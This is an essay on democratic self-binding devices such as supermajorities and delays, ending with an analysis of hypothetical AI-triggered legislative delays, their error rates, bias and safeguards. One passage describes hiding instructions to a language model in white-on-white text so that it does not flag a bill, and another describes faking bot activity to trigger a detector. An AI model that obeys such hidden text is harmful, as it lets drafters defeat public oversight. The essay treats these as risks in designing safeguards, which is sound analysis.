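Kis grants that a people isn't much like Ulysses, but he still tries to defend the idea that it can bind itself. Waldron's two main objections are from disagreement and from independent judgement. The second is that Ulysses' crew follow exact orders, while judges who enforce a constitution must interpret vague principles for themselves. Kis replies that members of parliament also use their own judgement, and often vote for things that most citizens oppose. He thinks that if disagreement and independent judgement rule out self-binding, then electing a parliament isn't self-government either, and Waldron wants to defend parliaments.

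Kis's alternative to the Ulysses story compares procedures rather than states of mind. If one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, calm and rational people have a reason to commit themselves to it, even though they will disagree about each decision it produces. For example, an ordinary voter has little reason to study a bill, while a member of parliament has time, staff and a real chance of affecting the outcome. People who disagree about particular laws can still accept this as evidence that a parliament is more likely to decide correctly.

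The people also need some way to stay in charge. Ulysses does this by giving orders in advance, and citizens do it afterwards by voting representatives out. Citizens can't vote judges out, but parliament can overrule judges by amending the constitution. Kis defends constitutional courts on this basis. Even well-meaning members of parliament sometimes give in to voters they think are mistaken, because they expect their rivals to do worse in office, and judges don't have that reason to give in.

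The objection from independent judgement hardly affects the three devices, because an official who checks whether a vote reached 60%, or who waits six months, has as little to interpret as Ulysses' crew. The comparison of procedures matters more. A wait or a second vote can plausibly make decisions more accurate if someone uses the time to gather information.

This is harder to say of a supermajority. Kis discusses a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a simple majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are. Kis doubts that this holds for millions of badly informed voters, so a better example is a parliament of 101 members, each with a 55% chance of judging a proposed change correctly.

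| | Simple majority | 60% needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adopting a good change | 84% | 16% |
| Chance of rejecting a bad change | 84% | 99.9% |

If good and bad proposals are equally common, simple majority decides 84% of them correctly and the 60% rule 58%. The 60% rule does less damage overall only if adopting a bad change is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That may be true of abolishing elections but is unlikely to be true of most amendments. So Kis's argument gives a people more reason to bind itself to a delay than to a general supermajority threshold.

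Kis wants amendments to be difficult, since otherwise a parliament could overturn every judgment it disliked. But he says the rules must not stop a broad and enduring coalition with strong and sustained popular support. Sweden's two-thirds rule would stop even a coalition like that if it held only 60% of the seats. Kis also admits that whether courts make better decisions about rights is an empirical question that nobody had tested systematically, and the same is true of thresholds.

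### Voting for the person one will become

There is another reason to doubt that a vote for a threshold is an act of self-restraint. Messner and Polborn's *Voting on Majority Rules* (2004) models voters of different ages who decide on reforms that impose a burden now and bring benefits over many years. Older voters are more cautious because they have less time left to benefit. When these voters choose the majority that future reforms will need, they pick a supermajority, partly because they expect to be older by the time the rule applies.

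Suppose, as a simplification, that people vote from the age of 20 and all die at 80, with equal numbers at every age. A reform that takes 28 years to repay its cost is worthwhile only for people with more than 28 years left, meaning those under 52. They make up 53% of voters, so the reform passes by simple majority.

Now suppose people vote today on the rule for reforms in ten years' time.

1. Those over 70 will be dead by then and stay at home. The median age of the rest is 45.
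2. The median voter will be 55 when the rule applies. She wants a reform to pass then only if it is worthwhile for someone of 55.
3. Such a reform has the support of everybody under 55, who are 58% of voters. So she wants a 58% threshold.
4. Younger voters want a lower threshold and older ones a higher one. A majority therefore prefers 58% to any alternative.

Ten years later, 53% vote for the reform with the 28-year payback, but it fails because the rule requires a larger majority. The same 53% would vote to scrap the rule, so it survives only if scrapping it also takes more than a simple majority.

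Ulysses had his crew tie him up because he distrusted the man he would be when he heard the song. These voters do nearly the opposite, trusting the people they will be at 55 and giving them extra power over everyone younger. In ten years, a sixth of the electorate will be people between 20 and 30 who had no vote on the rule. Their choice is more self-serving than self-binding, although nobody in the model acts in bad faith.

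The model doesn't cover reforms that help the old now and leave the young to repay the debt, such as higher pensions funded by borrowing. A supermajority rule would let the young block those. Older voters may also be cautious because of what they have seen, or want good things for their grandchildren. But the model gives a possible reason for a people to adopt a threshold calmly, by majority vote, and without considering its own weaknesses, so the vote alone doesn't tell us whether they were binding themselves.

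### Thresholds that someone else set

Two referendums on self-government make it less clear that devices that outsiders impose are the worst kind, which would follow if consent is what makes a device respectful.

Montenegro voted in May 2006 on leaving its union with Serbia. Its government wanted a simple majority to decide, while the parties that favoured the union threatened a boycott. The European Union proposed that independence require 55% of valid votes and a turnout of at least half. Montenegro's leaders disliked the threshold but needed European recognition of the result, and parliament wrote the 55% rule into the referendum law. Independence won 55.5% on a turnout of 86%, about 2,000 votes more than it needed.

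The 55% threshold was a poor example of a people binding itself, because Montenegrins had not asked for it and it applied only to leaving the union with Serbia. If 54% had voted for independence, it would have failed despite a lead of about 33,000 votes. The European Union had also accepted a smaller majority itself when Malta joined after a 54% vote in 2003.

But the rule was hardly paternalism either. Its main purpose was to get both sides to take part in one vote and accept the result, and the European Union didn't claim that Montenegrins needed help to know what they wanted. The rule worked reasonably well. The unionists took part, and although they complained about the count, Serbia recognised the new state within weeks. Outsiders can sometimes broker a rule that neither side would accept from the other. The parties' agreement to this one, even if grudging, was at least recent and came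 from the people the rule would affect.

Scotland's case was worse. In 1978, the British Parliament passed an act to create a Scottish assembly, subject to a referendum. George Cunningham, a Scot who was Labour MP for a London constituency, got an amendment through against the government's wishes. It required the minister to put the repeal of the act before Parliament if fewer than 40% of everyone entitled to vote in Scotland voted Yes.

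On 1 March 1979, Yes won 51.6% of the vote, by 1.23 million to 1.15 million. Only about 64% of the electorate voted, so this was 33% of those entitled to vote. At that turnout, Yes would have needed about 63% of the votes cast to meet the threshold. The rule in effect counted non-voters as No votes. Parliament could still have voted to keep the act, but the government fell that month. The Conservatives won the general election in May with the votes of about a third of the British electorate, about the same share as Yes had won in Scotland, and repealed the act in June.

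Most of the MPs who could vote on the amendment sat for seats outside Scotland. The rule restrained only the Scots, who had no vote on it and could not lift it, though one can describe it as the British people binding itself through its own parliament. It was also a poor test of whether support was settled, because nobody could tell whether a registered voter who did not vote was opposed, indifferent, ill or dead.

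Scots voted again in 1997, this time under a simple majority rule. On a turnout of 60%, 74% voted for a parliament. That was 45% of the electorate, enough to meet Cunningham's rule. A defender of the rule could say it was right to wait for a clear majority. But the wait lasted eighteen years, and for most of that time Scots had no vote in which they could have shown one.

### When a device is an insult

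The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism explains why it matters who sets a rule and for whom. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), she argues that paternalism is substituting one's own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is theirs to decide, because one thinks one's own is better. This is broader than the usual definition, because the paternalist need not be acting for the other person's good. For example, if I refuse to help a friend build shelves because I have decided that he relies too much on other people, I am being paternalistic even though I have left him as free as before, but I am not if I refuse because I am tired. On this account, paternalism is wrong because it is disrespectful, and a trivial interference can be as disrespectful as a large one.

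Waldron sees a similar attitude, a combination of self-assurance and mistrust, in people who put their principles beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. They are sure they are right, and they expect anyone who later disagrees to be wrong. Waluchow's responsible citizens could write the same rule in a different spirit, because they count themselves among those who may be wrong. So the text of a rule doesn't settle whether it is disrespectful, and we have to look at how it treats people.

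It matters whether those who set the rule are subject to it. A parliament that makes itself vote twice insults nobody. But when legislators apply a 60% rule to citizens' proposals and not to their own, as Utah's legislators tried to do for taxes, citizens can reasonably conclude that the legislators trust their own judgement more than the citizens'. The 40% rule of 1979 had the same fault, since Parliament had never required such a share before making any other large change.

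The reason for doubt matters too. Delaying exit from a customs union so that hospitals can find new suppliers doesn't rank anyone's judgement below anyone else's. But a government that imposed the same delay after announcing that the voters had been fooled would be making the comparison Shiffrin objects to, even if it was right about the facts.

A device that protects other people is usually not disrespectful in this sense, because how a majority treats a minority is not for the majority alone to decide. But many thresholds have mixed purposes, and the people they hold back may reasonably want to know which purpose applies to them.

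Shiffrin (2024), in her Tanner Lectures, also criticises the habit of seeing law and democracy mainly as ways to control untrustworthy agents and manage temptation and conflict. She accepts that they do these things, but thinks that focusing narrowly on them misses much of their value. The Ulysses story encourages this focus, because the crew only has to hold him still. A people that makes itself wait can also use the months to publish the evidence, hold hearings and let both sides answer each other. A voter who gets a leaflet, a debate and a second ballot has some reason to think that the others want to know her opinion, but she has little reason to think so if she has voted with a 57% majority three times and lost each time because a supermajority was required.

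## Delays triggered by an AI system

The devices discussed so far either apply to a whole class of decisions, such as all constitutional amendments, or are triggered by particular people, as when the House of Lords holds up a bill. An AI system could also trigger a delay by flagging an individual decision as badly drafted, rushed or the result of manipulation. Decisions it didn't flag would go ahead at the usual speed.

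No country appears to have a rule that lets an AI system trigger a delay, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for one. This may be partly because little has been written about the use of AI in legislatures, which the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov calls underexplored in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An AI-triggered delay is therefore hypothetical, although some of its parts exist.

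The closest proposal to a delay triggered by an AI system is a waiting period meant to protect votes from AI-driven campaigns. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI model with hidden backers drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations, directs the volunteers who collect signatures, and fills online forums with invented supporters. The measure wins 58% of the vote. Altman would require a period of moderated public debate between every citizens' initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote on it, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular initiative looked suspicious.

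His two real examples of hurried votes fit this remedy less well, because rulers called them and a wait for citizens' initiatives would have affected neither. Qataris had only a few weeks' notice of the 2024 referendum that abolished legislative elections, and Hungary organised its 2025 consultation on Ukraine's membership of the European Union about as quickly.

The *Colorado Self-Executing AI Regulation Statute* (2026), a citizen's proposal for a ballot initiative, has an automatic trigger but no delay. A monitoring system would count how often Coloradans interact with AI services. If the count reached ten million interactions a day, the legislature would have to respond on the record within 30 days. If it reached the final level, a set of regulations would take effect without another vote.

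### Four designs

A delay triggered by an AI system could give that system a little power or a great deal. Suppose a parliament has passed a law on leaving a customs union, and the system reports that the law has no rules for importing medicines.

1. **Flag only.** Parliament receives the report and decides whether to wait.
2. **Fixed wait.** The report starts a wait of six months, a length that parliament or the voters set beforehand.
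3. **Variable wait.** The system also chooses how long the wait lasts, or how large a majority the law needs afterwards.
4. **Open-ended wait.** The law waits until the system examines it again and no longer flags it.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks transfers of power in the opposite direction, from a company that controls an AI system to the public. The company could do anything from asking the public for advice about the system (Level 1) to letting the public choose when and how it makes decisions about the system (Level 5). At Level 4, the company commits in advance to a binding public process that starts automatically when a given condition is met. A fixed wait has the same form, except that the people make the commitment and an AI system detects the condition.

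Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up a level is risky if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if adversaries can manipulate the process. They are writing about citizens who take part as equals. An AI system represents nobody, so there is more reason to be cautious about giving it the power to start a delay.

An AI system that can vary the waiting period has much more power if it can also vary the required majority. By raising the requirement from 50% to 60%, it can turn a 57% win into a defeat, which changes the outcome rather than delaying it. An open-ended wait is like the officer holding the man on the bridge after he has said he knows about the danger, and letting him go only if the officer likes his answer. Even if the system is usually right, such a wait doesn't reliably end when the voters are informed and sure.

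### What parliaments already do with AI

So far, governments and parliaments have used AI mostly to save time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and spot possible filibusters, which could have helped the Lords during the assisted dying bill. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

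Some uses of AI come closer to triggering a delay. According to De Vrieze's *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*, Italy's parliament has tried out AI that checks amendments against constitutional and legal constraints, and the French National Assembly has tools that compare bills with existing law. In both cases, people decide what to do with the results.

At the end of 2025, Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, decided to lower the tax on remote gambling in steps from 6% to 4%. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* explains that the clause for 2026 mentioned only "skill games" and left out games of chance, while the clauses for later years included both. Online casinos therefore owed no gambling tax for 2026, which would have cost the state about €2 million a month. According to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article in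 a newsletter about modern parliaments, the bill had passed ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office.

People found the mistake first, although Stokel-Walker's account gives the impression that an AI tool did. Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, which relays a WIRED report, credits a gambling operator's lawyer. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) credits opposition MP Aivar Kokk with discovering it and telling the public broadcaster.

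After reading the news, Luukas Ilves, a former senior official for digital policy, wanted to see whether AI would have caught the error. He gave the law and its amendments to Claude and Gemini, AI models made by Anthropic and Google, and asked whether the texts contained inconsistencies. ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* reports that, by Ilves's account, both identified the problem immediately. This is good evidence that such systems can find a serious drafting error, but Ilves tested them on a law he already knew was faulty, so his test gives no evidence about false alarms.

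In three or four hours, Ilves built a tool called Apsakaleidja ("Mistake Finder"), which checks every bill before the Riigikogu for broken references, arithmetic errors, impossible dates, and contradictions between the bill and its explanatory memorandum. Officials told him they had already used it to correct other mistakes. But he admitted that some of the problems it rated "high risk" were "very pedantic", and Assodigitale reports that the tool gave that rating to 102 of the 112 bills it listed.

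Ilves has considered having the tool automatically email committee chairs when it finds something serious, which would be the flag-only design. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, supports using AI to check bills but wants people to stay in charge. The blog post *Using A.I. to Improve Government* quotes him as saying that a mistake found by AI is no different from one found by a person, and that correcting it is still up to parliament, the courts or the administration.

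The Riigikogu corrected the law in February 2026. SBC News (2026) reports that the state had meanwhile encouraged operators to pay voluntarily. A fixed wait of six months would have been a clumsy remedy for a few missing words. If someone had noticed the omission in December, parliament could have added the words within days.

### A brake that runs on a formula

Sweden already uses an automatic trigger in its public income pension, which affects millions of people. If the system's balance ratio (assets divided by liabilities) falls below one, a "brake" can reduce indexation, the yearly adjustment of pensions. According to the pensions magazine IPE, the mechanism is meant to keep the system sustainable without a discretionary political decision each time.

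People who dislike a pension cut can see where it came from, because the formula is public and anyone with the accounts can repeat the calculation. The ratio measures the state of the pension system, regardless of who proposed what. None of this is true of an AI system's finding that a vote was rushed.

The brake is not fully independent of politics. When the financial crisis was about to set it off for the first time, in 2010, the Riksdag changed the formula to spread the cut over several years. This can be seen as a failure of self-binding or as a sensible use of the power to lift a rule. In either case, an automatic device that hurts many voters at once is likely to face pressure for an exception.

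The brake could lower pensions automatically in a deficit, but for years a surplus could grow indefinitely. In 2026 the Riksdag finally added a "gas" mechanism, which distributes part of the surplus if the ratio exceeds 1.15. The original design covered only deficits because those were what its designers worried about. People who are worried about rash changes would probably build a similarly one-sided AI trigger, which would flag rashness in a vote to leave a customs union but not in a vote to stay.

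### Twenty-seven delayed laws

Suppose a parliament passes 200 laws a year, of which 10 have a serious flaw. An AI system catches 80% of the flawed laws and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

- Of the 10 flawed laws, it flags 8 and misses 2.
- Of the 190 sound laws, it flags 19.
- So 27 laws wait, and 8 of them, or 30%, have a serious flaw.

The system correctly leaves nine in ten sound laws unflagged, yet most of its flags are wrong, because there are 19 sound laws for every flawed one. A flag still raises the chance that a law is flawed from 5% to 30%. That is a good reason to have a lawyer reread the law, which might take a day, but a much weaker reason to delay it for six months. If all 27 flagged laws waited that long, the sound ones would be delayed by a total of nine and a half years.

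Somebody also has to decide how suspicious a law must look before the system flags it. The table gives three plausible settings for the same system.

| Setting | Flawed laws flagged | Sound laws flagged | Laws delayed | Share rightly delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 2% | 5 | 4 | 9 | 56% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 8 | 19 | 27 | 30% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 30% | 9 | 57 | 66 | 14% |

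Going from the top row to the bottom catches four more flawed laws and delays 53 more sound ones. An engineer could perhaps make that change in an afternoon, whereas changing Sweden's two-thirds rule will take two votes and an election. Whoever chooses the setting therefore has a kind of constitutional power, even if the choice looks technical. Colorado's initiative has this problem too, because its final trigger depends on when a board decides, under its own rule, that the state's AI infrastructure is "fully mature".

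The Estonian tool had an extreme setting and rated 102 of 112 bills as high risk. If 6 of the bills had a serious flaw and the tool rated all 6 as high risk, the other 96 high-risk ratings would have been wrong. The ratings did little harm because they triggered nothing automatically, and Ilves had called the tool a rough first version. But if each high-risk rating had started a waiting period, about nine tenths of the country's bills would have been on hold.

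An overall error rate can also hide a bias. Suppose that half of the 190 sound laws expand public services and half cut them, and that the system wrongly flags 4% of one kind and 16% of the other. It then delays about 4 laws of the first kind and 15 of the second. The overall error rate is still 10%, but the system delays one side's laws four times as often as the other's.

All these figures depend on knowing which laws were flawed. A lawyer can check for missing words or broken references, but there is no comparable way to check whether a majority was hasty. Nevada's second votes come closest, but the eight pairs discussed earlier span almost thirty years, and their results also reflect changes in turnout and circumstances. Without a list of hasty votes, nobody can measure whether a system catches 80% of them.

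### Arguments for the trigger

Someone who wants an AI system to start a fixed wait could argue as follows:

1. The wait only gives people time and information, and they still decide.
2. The people authorised the trigger in advance.
3. An AI system is less partisan than a speaker or an upper house, which would otherwise decide what has to wait.
4. So a delay that the system starts is at least as legitimate as one that politicians start.

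The claim that the wait only informs voters is plausible when the system points out a gap. Voters who learn that the exit law doesn't cover medicines can judge for themselves how much that matters. The claim is less plausible when the system reports that voters were manipulated. That accusation may change votes because of its source, whether or not anyone has checked it.

Altman's worries about persuasion support both sides here. He expects AI campaigns to send each voter a different message, suited to their values and biases. A retiree might hear that immigration threatens pensions, while a young environmentalist hears about overpopulation. If so, voters no longer argue about the same claims, and officials may not know what the claims were. A system that could detect thousands of coordinated fake accounts would give the public information that people could hardly find on their own.

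But a system that can write a persuasive message for every voter can also write a persuasive explanation of why it raised a flag. The wait might then become a campaign for the status quo, with the system as the most effective campaigner. It would also give the original campaigners six more months to send messages. It is uncertain how serious either danger is, because Altman relies heavily on an imagined case and says only that the faked recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election may have affected the result.

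Even if every voter agrees, an AI trigger is harder to authorise than a 60% rule, because an AI system changes whenever its developer updates it. Voters know what they are agreeing to with a 60% rule, since 60% will mean the same in thirty years. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, interviewed by Stokel-Walker, worries about sudden model changes, outages and the leverage of suppliers. Voters who approved a trigger one year could find a quite different one operating the next, without having been asked.

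Defining the system in the constitution may not help, because the definition could become outdated. Bar-Siman-Tov describes how the European Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act listed the techniques it covered but left out generative AI, which produces text and images, because policymakers hadn't yet thought of it. By the time lawmakers finished the Act, generative AI was the most discussed kind of AI, and constitutions usually have to last much longer than the Act took to pass.

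Christoph Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that German constitutional law traces public power back to the people in two ways. Any interference with freedom or property needs a basis in a statute, and the officials who exercise power must owe their appointment to a government that parliament chose. Private bodies may exercise some public power, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. A statute could authorise an AI trigger, but nobody appointed the system as officials are appointed, so its defenders would have to rely on its expertise. That defence is reasonable for checking cross-references and arithmetic but weak for judging whether a country has made up its mind.

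People may also approve a trigger for the wrong reasons. Engel and two colleagues ran an experiment in which participants paid tax on their earnings and could spend money to gain influence over which charity received the tax. Participants were willing to pay for more influence. Most of them correctly expected the others to like the same charities as they did, and Engel concluded that they wanted a say mainly to get the outcome they preferred, rather than out of support for democratic procedure. Voters might likewise approve an AI trigger because they expect it to delay other people's proposals, and lose interest when it delays their own.

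The remaining claim, about partisanship, has some merit. A model has no seat to lose and no party whip to obey, while seven peers accounted for most of the amendments to the assisted dying bill. But a model without a party can still have a moral outlook. Engel and his colleagues gave Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral several versions of the trolley problem. In the simplest, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. All four models chose to divert it more often than human participants did. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge, or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude was very reluctant and the other three were quite willing.

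The experimenters then told the models which moral view to follow. Gemini mostly complied, Mistral changed somewhat, Llama hardly changed, and Claude resisted the instruction to save the greater number. Newer versions may behave differently. But bills on assisted dying, abortion and conscription raise similar questions, so whether a system flagged such a bill could depend on which company sold it to the government.

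Engel's experiments also show that outsiders can detect such leanings by testing, which is harder to do with a politician. So defenders can claim at most that an AI system's partisanship is easier to measure. That would be an advantage if someone measured it and published the results.

### Arguments against it

The most basic objection to a delay triggered by an AI system is that it depends on what people have chosen. Unlike a waiting period for every amendment, it singles some people out, much as a parliament would if it made only one region wait.

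The strength of this objection depends on what the system looks for. If a bill's memorandum promises a 5.5% tax but the bill exempts the casinos, a system that flags the mismatch is comparing the bill with what its own authors said they wanted. Correcting the difference, like correcting any drafting error, isn't paternalism. If the system instead looks for unwise policies, its designers' opinions decide which majorities have to wait, and the delay has little to do with soft paternalism.

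An AI system could trigger a delay based on signs of haste, such as a bill's quick passage or a recent terrorist attack, without judging the bill's merits. But parliament could write such a rule without AI, for example by making every law that passes within thirty days of its introduction wait three months. That rule would be cruder, but everyone could predict when it applied.

Estonia's government draws a similar line for its own offices. According to Assodigitale, Kirke Maar of the state programme Eesti.ai considers automation appropriate where officials apply rules that anyone can verify, but wants a person involved from the start where a decision means weighing competing interests. Under that distinction, an AI system could check a cross-reference, but a person would need to be involved in deciding whether a majority is settled.

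A trigger that reacts to manipulation would also give people a reason to fake manipulation. Suppose a system delays any referendum result if it finds many automated accounts on the winning side. The losing side could then run thousands of clumsy fake accounts that praise its opponents' proposal, and get the delay it wanted. Engel describes how someone can hide instructions to a language model in a document, for instance in white letters on a white background, so that human readers won't see them. A drafter could use this trick to keep the system from delaying a bill.

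Another objection is that repeated flags amount to a veto. Suppose each flag delays a bill by six months, and each time parliament amends the bill, the system finds a new problem in the amended text. Three flags would delay the bill by eighteen months, more than the Lords' minimum delay of thirteen, and a bill from the last third of a four-year term would die at the election. If the wait is open-ended, one persistent error is enough to block a sound law, because a system that wrongly flags a text will probably make the same mistake when it examines that text again.

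Critics can also object that nobody can challenge the system's reasons. De Vrieze argues that if members of parliament and their staff cannot examine how an AI tool reached a conclusion, they cannot legitimately rely on it when they scrutinise laws. Engel points out that even specialists learn how the most capable models work mainly by running experiments on them. He adds that human brains are at least as opaque, but that people have had thousands of years of practice dealing with one another.

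This objection matters less when people can check the conclusion directly. Someone who hears that a clause omits games of chance can read the clause, however the system noticed the omission. Invented problems are a nuisance, but Engel thinks human supervisors usually spot them. Opacity is a serious defect when no such check is possible, as with a finding that voters didn't really mean their vote, because people then have to trust the system.

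Finally, the system's developer has its own interests. Engel notes that private companies built all the most capable models, and that apart from Mistral, which is French, the serious competitors are American or Chinese. A parliament that relied on one of their models would be letting a foreign company's product determine which of its laws take effect on time, possibly including laws that tax or regulate that company. This would be a problem even without deliberate interference, because the company decides what the model learns and which answers it should avoid.

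A parliament could reduce the problem by using three systems from different developers and starting a wait only if at least two of them flag a law. In the example with 200 laws, suppose each system has the same error rates as before and they make their mistakes independently. At least two systems would then flag about 9 of the 10 flawed laws and about 5 of the 190 sound ones. About 14 laws would wait, and nearly two thirds of them would be flawed. But Engel thinks that different models have probably learned from similar data, so they will share some mistakes. If they made all the same mistakes, the second and third systems would not improve the results.

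### Testing the safeguards

Defenders could accept much of this criticism and limit the system's power. There are five obvious ways to do this, each with its own difficulty.

**Ending the wait by simple majority.** If the majority that passed a law can also end the wait, a false alarm leads to one extra vote instead of a six-month delay, so the 19 sound laws in the example would hardly be affected. But party discipline could make the vote routine, and the 8 flawed laws would take effect with the rest. A minimum wait of two weeks would at least give opponents and journalists time to read the report.

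The effect of the wait depends heavily on the majority needed to lift it. If it took two thirds, an AI flag and a third of the members could hold up any law, so the system's flags would in effect determine which laws need a two-thirds majority. Delays are even harder to design for referendums. Another popular vote to lift the wait would take about as long as the wait itself, and letting parliament lift it would give representatives control over a decision the people had made. A delay after a referendum would therefore have to be short and end automatically.

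The system should publish a report that identifies the passage and the defect, so that people can check and dispute the finding. Under a stricter rule, a flag would start a waiting period only if it came with a reason people could check. This would exclude most findings of haste or manipulation and keep most findings of drafting errors, which seems about right. It would also make it harder for the system's explanation to work as propaganda, because readers could compare it with the text.

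Somebody should also be accountable for each flag. SBC News (2026) reports that the chancellery of the Riigikogu dismissed an official after the gambling-tax error, although it said the error was not the only reason. Dismissal would mean nothing to a model, but an official could confirm each flag before the wait starts and sign the published report. At 27 flags a year, this would be a manageable one a fortnight or so. The fixed wait would then be close to the flag-only design, since a person would start the delay.

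The official should also look at some laws that the system didn't flag. In the example, 2 of the 173 unflagged laws are seriously flawed. Ruth Fox, the director of the Hansard Society, told Stokel-Walker that officials already recognise the risk of treating AI results as a crutch. If lawyers stopped reading laws that the system hadn't flagged, they might miss errors they would have caught without it.

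Limiting the AI system to one delay per proposal answers the objection about vetoes, because a majority that has waited once is free to proceed. But somebody has to decide whether an amended bill is still the same proposal. Messner and Polborn doubted that anyone could do this objectively, and in Britain the Speaker does it under the Parliament Act. Relying on a person brings back part of the worry about partisanship that the AI system was supposed to remove. Governments could also get a harmless early draft flagged, wait once, and then add the controversial clause. To prevent that, the exemption from further delay would have to cover only the parts of a bill that the system had examined.

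**Expiry.** The wait should end on a fixed date, even if the system still flags the law or has broken down. The arrangement as a whole should also end after a few years unless parliament renews it. Ovadya and colleagues allow for something similar, decisions that are binding for only two years. Each renewal could approve one particular version of the system, so that the developer couldn't change it without asking. Parliament would then be using an old version while better ones existed, perhaps one that made more mistakes, but predictability probably matters more for a constitutional device.

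**Independent audit.** Altman proposes public bodies, much like electoral commissions, with the power and expertise to audit AI systems used in campaigns and government. If an AI system triggers delays, auditors should publish how often it wrongly flags each kind of law. They would quickly detect a large bias, such as the error rates of 4% and 16% in the earlier example. A smaller difference, such as 8% against 12%, would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single year. Auditors would need about five years of laws to be fairly confident of it, and the developer would probably have replaced the system by then.

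Auditors could get around this by testing the system on bills they write themselves. They could submit thousands of pairs of bills that are identical except for their direction. For example, one bill might raise a tax by a percentage point and the other lower it, or one might take the country out of a customs union and the other take it in. A neutral system would flag both bills in a pair equally often. Few human gatekeepers would agree to such a test, which applies May's neutrality condition.

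There may be good reasons for some differences, since leaving a union may be harder to reverse than joining one. But parliament should state those reasons in the law and decide how much difference they justify, instead of leaving that to the developer. The audit can show whether the system treats a vote to leave and a vote to stay alike, but like the error rates, it cannot show whether either vote was hasty. Finding that out would still require a second vote.
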